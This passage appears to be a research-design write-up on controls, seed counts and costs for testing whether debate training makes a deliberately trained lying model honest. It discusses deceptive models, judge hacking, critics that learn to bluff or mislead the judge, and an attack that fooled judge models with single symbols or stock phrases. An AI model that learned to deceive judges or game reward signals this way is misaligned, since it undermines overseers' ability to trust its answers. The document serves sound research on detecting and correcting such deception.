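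Fine-tuning can change a model's style and damage its abilities whatever the examples contain. Researchers can check for this with a truthful persuader, a model fine-tuned for just as long on persuasive arguments for true answers. Its examples should cover the same questions as the liar's and be similar in length. Suppose that after debate training, the judge accepts assigned falsehoods 15 percentage points more often from both the liar and the truthful persuader. Debate training has then made both models more persuasive, and the liar's earlier training in lying doesn't explain the gain.

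The liar should be able to answer the training questions. Otherwise its false answers may come from ignorance, and an honest attempt may earn no more than a lie. Brown and colleagues checked each question once, but a model that guesses among four options will pass that check a quarter of the time. If the model knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest, about 6% of the questions that passed would be lucky guesses. Asking each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, would reduce this to about 0.4%.

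Researchers should also leave some topics out of training. If the model stops lying on those too, it has learned more than which answers win on the topics it debated. Brown and colleagues' liar passed this test, except when it was instructed to keep failing on health questions. When they told the debaters to write a haiku before answering health questions normally, improvement still spread between topics. So an odd difference in format may be too easy a test. A harder one would leave out a topic on which the liar has learned a separate reason to lie.

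### Controls for the reward

The most important control trains the liar with the same judge but no opponent. This tests whether the judge alone makes the liar honest, which is a serious possibility because models in the closest existing experiments recovered without an opponent.

The comparison is fair only if the proposer gets the same amount of training whether it debates or works alone. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer learned more slowly when debating, so the same number of steps didn't mean the same amount of training.

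A comparison also needs to control for the amount of text, because otherwise the effect of more text could be credited to the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, imitated debate training without changing any weights. It sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with the judge. As a control, it gave proposers working without a critic enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal mathematical proofs.

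Another version should give the liar ground-truth reward, which depends only on whether its answer is correct. If the liar keeps lying even then, the cause is something other than the judge or the opponent. The liar may try honest answers too rarely to learn from them, or the training may be too short.

The experiment also needs a liar trained on rewards unrelated to the judge's verdict on each answer. A simple way to do this is to shuffle the verdicts among the eight answers the liar gives to a question. The rewards keep the same average and spread but no longer favour honest answers. This control rules out the explanation that any further reinforcement learning would have broken the habit of lying.

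That explanation is more plausible because random rewards can have large effects. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train OLMo-2, a 7B model, on prompts that asked it to solve a maths problem but contained random tokens in place of the problem. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that such training can bring out abilities that the model already has but rarely uses. A model that has been trained to lie but still knows the right answers has an unused ability of this kind.

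The effect of random rewards depends on the model, so a researcher can't rely on a random-reward control from a study of another model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths test but did little for Llama 3.1 8B, or made it worse. The paper suggests that Qwen may have seen the test questions before. Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems, so earlier exposure to the questions can't fully explain the effect.

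The reference model for the drift penalty also needs to be chosen carefully, because the penalty pulls the trained model toward the reference model's habits, honest or not, whatever the judge decides. The cleanest choice is to leave the penalty out. If training is unstable without it, every version should use the same reference model and penalty strength, and the run with shuffled verdicts will show the effect of the penalty alone.

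Studies that vary judge quality need one more control to separate the effect of a smaller penalty for lying from that of a noisier one. Brown and colleagues point out that a judge of strength c could instead give a constant reward of 1 − c for accepting a lie, which would keep the average reward the same but remove the noise.

### Controls for the opponent

Researchers should compare an honest opponent whose weights are frozen, one that keeps learning, and no opponent. The evidence conflicts on which works better. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the best solutions against unselected critiques worked about as well as also selecting the best critiques. But its main results cover 28 questions, and it could not rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

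A frozen opponent may fail to catch the liar's new lies, while one that learns from the ordinary debate reward may start to bluff. If the liar becomes honest only against the learning opponent, the opponent's ability to adapt to new lies probably matters. If the liar becomes equally honest against both, it doesn't need an opponent that adapts.

Researchers also need to check during training whether the opponent stays honest. They can ask it neutrally whether an answer is right and count how often it attacks answers it has just called right. An opponent that does this often is no longer honest, even if it was at the start. Rewarding it for correct verdicts would discourage this, but the experiment would then depend on known answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

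Before spending money on debate training, researchers should test whether the opponent recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, since Elasky and colleagues found that a critic didn't help otherwise. Answers that the lying model gives before debate training would make a good test set, because an opponent that catches ordinary mistakes may still miss deliberate lies.

Giving the proposer and critic separate weights removes another explanation for the results. When they share weights, practice in one role changes behaviour in the other. A liar might become honest because the critic's practice at exposing falsehoods affected its answers, or stay dishonest because the critic's bluffing affected them. Neither result would show much about the effect of the proposer's own reward.

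Keeping separate weights for the two debaters takes less extra memory with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights for each debater and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both debaters would still come from the same original model, so they might overlook the same flaws. It would be useful to also run a version with an unrelated model as the opponent.

### Tests on the trained liar

A judge not used in training can show whether the model has become a better liar in general or has learned the weaknesses of one judge (judge hacking). If the training judge accepts more of the model's lies and the new judge doesn't, judge hacking is the likelier explanation.

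However, different judges often share weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports an attack that used responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly approved 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5 72B approved 66.8% and GPT-4o approved 14.6%. The review also cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A trick learned on one judge could therefore work on another company's judge, so a sample of human verdicts would be a stronger check.

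Researchers can also test old checkpoints (saved versions of a debater) against new ones, as Kenton and colleagues did. When both debaters learn, a steady win rate can mean that they have stopped improving or that they are improving at the same pace. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill as a debater's win rate against other checkpoints.

For a liar, these results are more useful when recorded separately for lies and true answers. Suppose the final liar gets 60% of its lies past the first critic but only 25% past the last one. The lies have probably survived because the model had no better option, and more training against the last critic might remove them. If old critics start beating new lies, the debaters may be cycling.

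As a tougher test, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic against it. This resembles measuring what game theorists call exploitability, or how well a strategy does against its worst possible opponent. In a large game nobody can compute that opponent exactly, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained one using search and reinforcement learning. It learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for mastering board games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the same kind of test to an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. It notes that a small network was enough because fixing the opponent turns a game with many changing players into a single-player problem.

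A small fall in the proposer's reward doesn't show that the proposer is honest, because lies that the critic can't refute would also keep winning. The fall might also be small because the critic's extra training stalled.

A large fall is ambiguous as well, unless researchers split it by type of answer. Here are some invented results for a frozen proposer:

| After more critic training | True answers accepted | Lies accepted | Likely reason |
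|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 70% | |
| Result A | 78% | 68% | The critic found little that was new |
| Result B | 78% | 30% | The critic learned to expose lies |
| Result C | 40% | 35% | The critic learned to mislead the judge |

Result B would be encouraging for further debate training, since honesty has a much larger advantage than before. In Result C, honesty's advantage has shrunk from 10 points to 5, even though the judge accepts half as many lies.

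### How many runs are enough

Two training runs with identical settings can end differently because the random seed affects things like the order of the data and the answers the model samples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with only the seed changed and found that the results varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

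The random-reward experiments show that a single run can make uninformative rewards look effective. In one comparison, Mao and colleagues trained a model 16 times on responses from an earlier version of the same model. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, uses a standard formula for the number of seeds that each version of an experiment needs:

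n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ².

Here Δ is the difference that the researcher wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. With the usual choices of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.84. This gives:

| Standard deviation between runs | Seeds to detect 10 points | Seeds to detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|
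| 5 points | 4 | 1 |
| 10 points | 16 | 4 |
| 15 points | 36 | 9 |

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, but runs that start from a model trained to lie could vary more, since some may find honest answers early and others may never find them. The formula also gives too few runs when the number is very small, because researchers have to estimate σ from those same runs, so six runs are safer where it gives four.

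Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that the same model's scores on small sets of competition problems varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error for one test is about 4.4 points with 500 questions and 3.1 with 1,000.

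### A minimal experiment

An experiment that covers the main explanations would need six versions:

| Version | Starting model | Opponent | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Liar | Honest at first, keeps learning | Judge's verdicts |
| Frozen critic | Liar | Honest, frozen | Judge's verdicts |
| No opponent | Liar | None | Judge's verdicts |
| Shuffled verdicts | Liar | Honest at first, keeps learning | Judge's verdicts in random order |
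| Known answers | Liar | None | Ground truth |
| Truthful persuader | Model fine-tuned on true arguments | Honest at first, keeps learning | Judge's verdicts |

This design tests the original model, before any fine-tuning, but doesn't train it in debate. Skipping that training saves money, and the truthful persuader already shows how much an honest model gains from the same debates.

Each version gets six runs, which should start from different models because results from a single liar might depend on a quirk of that model. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers can train six liars and six truthful persuaders with different seeds.

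The liars should lie in about 90% of debates and answer neutral questions correctly. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight answers will include at least one honest answer for the reward to reinforce. A liar that is honest only 1% of the time would be a harder test, but if it failed to change, the likely reason would be a shortage of honest answers. That test makes more sense after the easier version has worked.

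Every version trains for 100 steps, with separate weights, no drift penalty and the same number of proposer updates. The judge should be weak enough to accept many of the liar's answers when it reads them without a critique. Otherwise the run without an opponent will probably make the liar honest, leaving no improvement to gain from adding a critic.

At the start, after 50 steps and at the end, the researchers measure:

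- the lie rate in debates, on 500 questions from the training topics and 500 from topics left out
- how often a judge not used in training accepts assigned lies on the same questions
- the lie rate in a setting other than debate
- the total share of false answers, including those to neutral questions
- the opponent's own lie rate.

Conclusions should rest on the results at step 100 rather than at each run's best step, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers couldn't tell which step was best.

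The researchers should also write down the decision rule before training starts. The main comparison is between the lie rates on the left-out topics with real verdicts and with shuffled ones. A difference counts as real if its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the separate runs, excludes zero. If the interval includes zero, the result counts as "no large change" only if the 90% interval also lies entirely within 20 points of zero. Anything else is inconclusive, because failing to find a difference in a few noisy runs isn't evidence that there is none.

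The same test then settles the other questions:

1. If real verdicts reduce lying more than shuffled ones do, the reward has made the liar more honest in debates. If lying also falls more outside debates, the change is broader than the debate format.
2. The opponent gets credit only if lying falls more with it than without it.
3. If assigned lies become more convincing to the new judge than they do with shuffled verdicts, the reward has made the model a better liar. If its lie rate has also fallen, the outcome is mixed.
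4. A result of "no large change" counts against debate only if the known-answers version did reduce lying. If it didn't, the training was too weak to test anything.

If lying almost disappears even with shuffled verdicts, the researchers have built a fragile liar and should start again with a sturdier one.

With a standard deviation of 10 points and six runs per version, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either side of the measured difference, and the 90% interval about 10.5 points. The experiment could detect a large effect but could not reliably detect one of five points. That seems acceptable for a first test, because debate that reduced a model's lying only from 90% to 85% would not have solved the problem.

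### What it would cost

The 2026 debate experiments with Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics cost about $250 per 100-step run. Each step included 512 debates and used roughly 5 million input tokens, 2 million generated tokens and 4 million training tokens. At that price, 36 runs would cost about $9,000.

Those runs used Tinker, a service that trains open models for a fee, and it no longer offers the same models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* page, as it stood in October 2026, lists Qwen3-30B and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, among the models that the company retired in June. Applying the prices on that page to the same token counts gives these estimates:

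| Debater | Input, output and training, per million tokens | 100 steps | 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original prices | $0.12, $0.30, $0.36 | about $250 | $9,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.18, $0.45, $0.396 | $340 | $12,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.195, $0.60, $0.44 | $390 | $14,200 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.45, $1.335, $1.177 | $960 | $34,700 |

Qwen3.6-35B is the closest replacement for the original debater, and Qwen3-8B could then be the weaker judge. The full $34,700 is an overestimate because not every version trains two debaters. A run without an opponent would cost roughly a quarter as much as a full debate, and freezing the critic would save about a quarter of the cost of a full debate. With these savings, the six versions would cost about $25,000. Using Qwen3-8B as the debater would reduce that to about $10,000, but the researchers would need to find a weaker judge elsewhere.

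The extras are fairly cheap. Having the judge read every debate would add about $1,000. Training the critic for another 50 steps against each of the six final liars from the debate version would add about $2,200, and playing five checkpoints of each debater against each other on 200 questions would add about $50 per run. The total is roughly $28,000 with the larger model, excluding failed runs and early experiments to find settings that work.

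If the result is "no large change", the experiment might need longer runs. In Verma's experiments, the measured scores lagged behind changes in the model by about 50 to 100 steps, so a liar that looks unchanged at step 100 might already be changing. Continuing the debate and shuffled-verdict versions to step 200 would cost about another $11,600.
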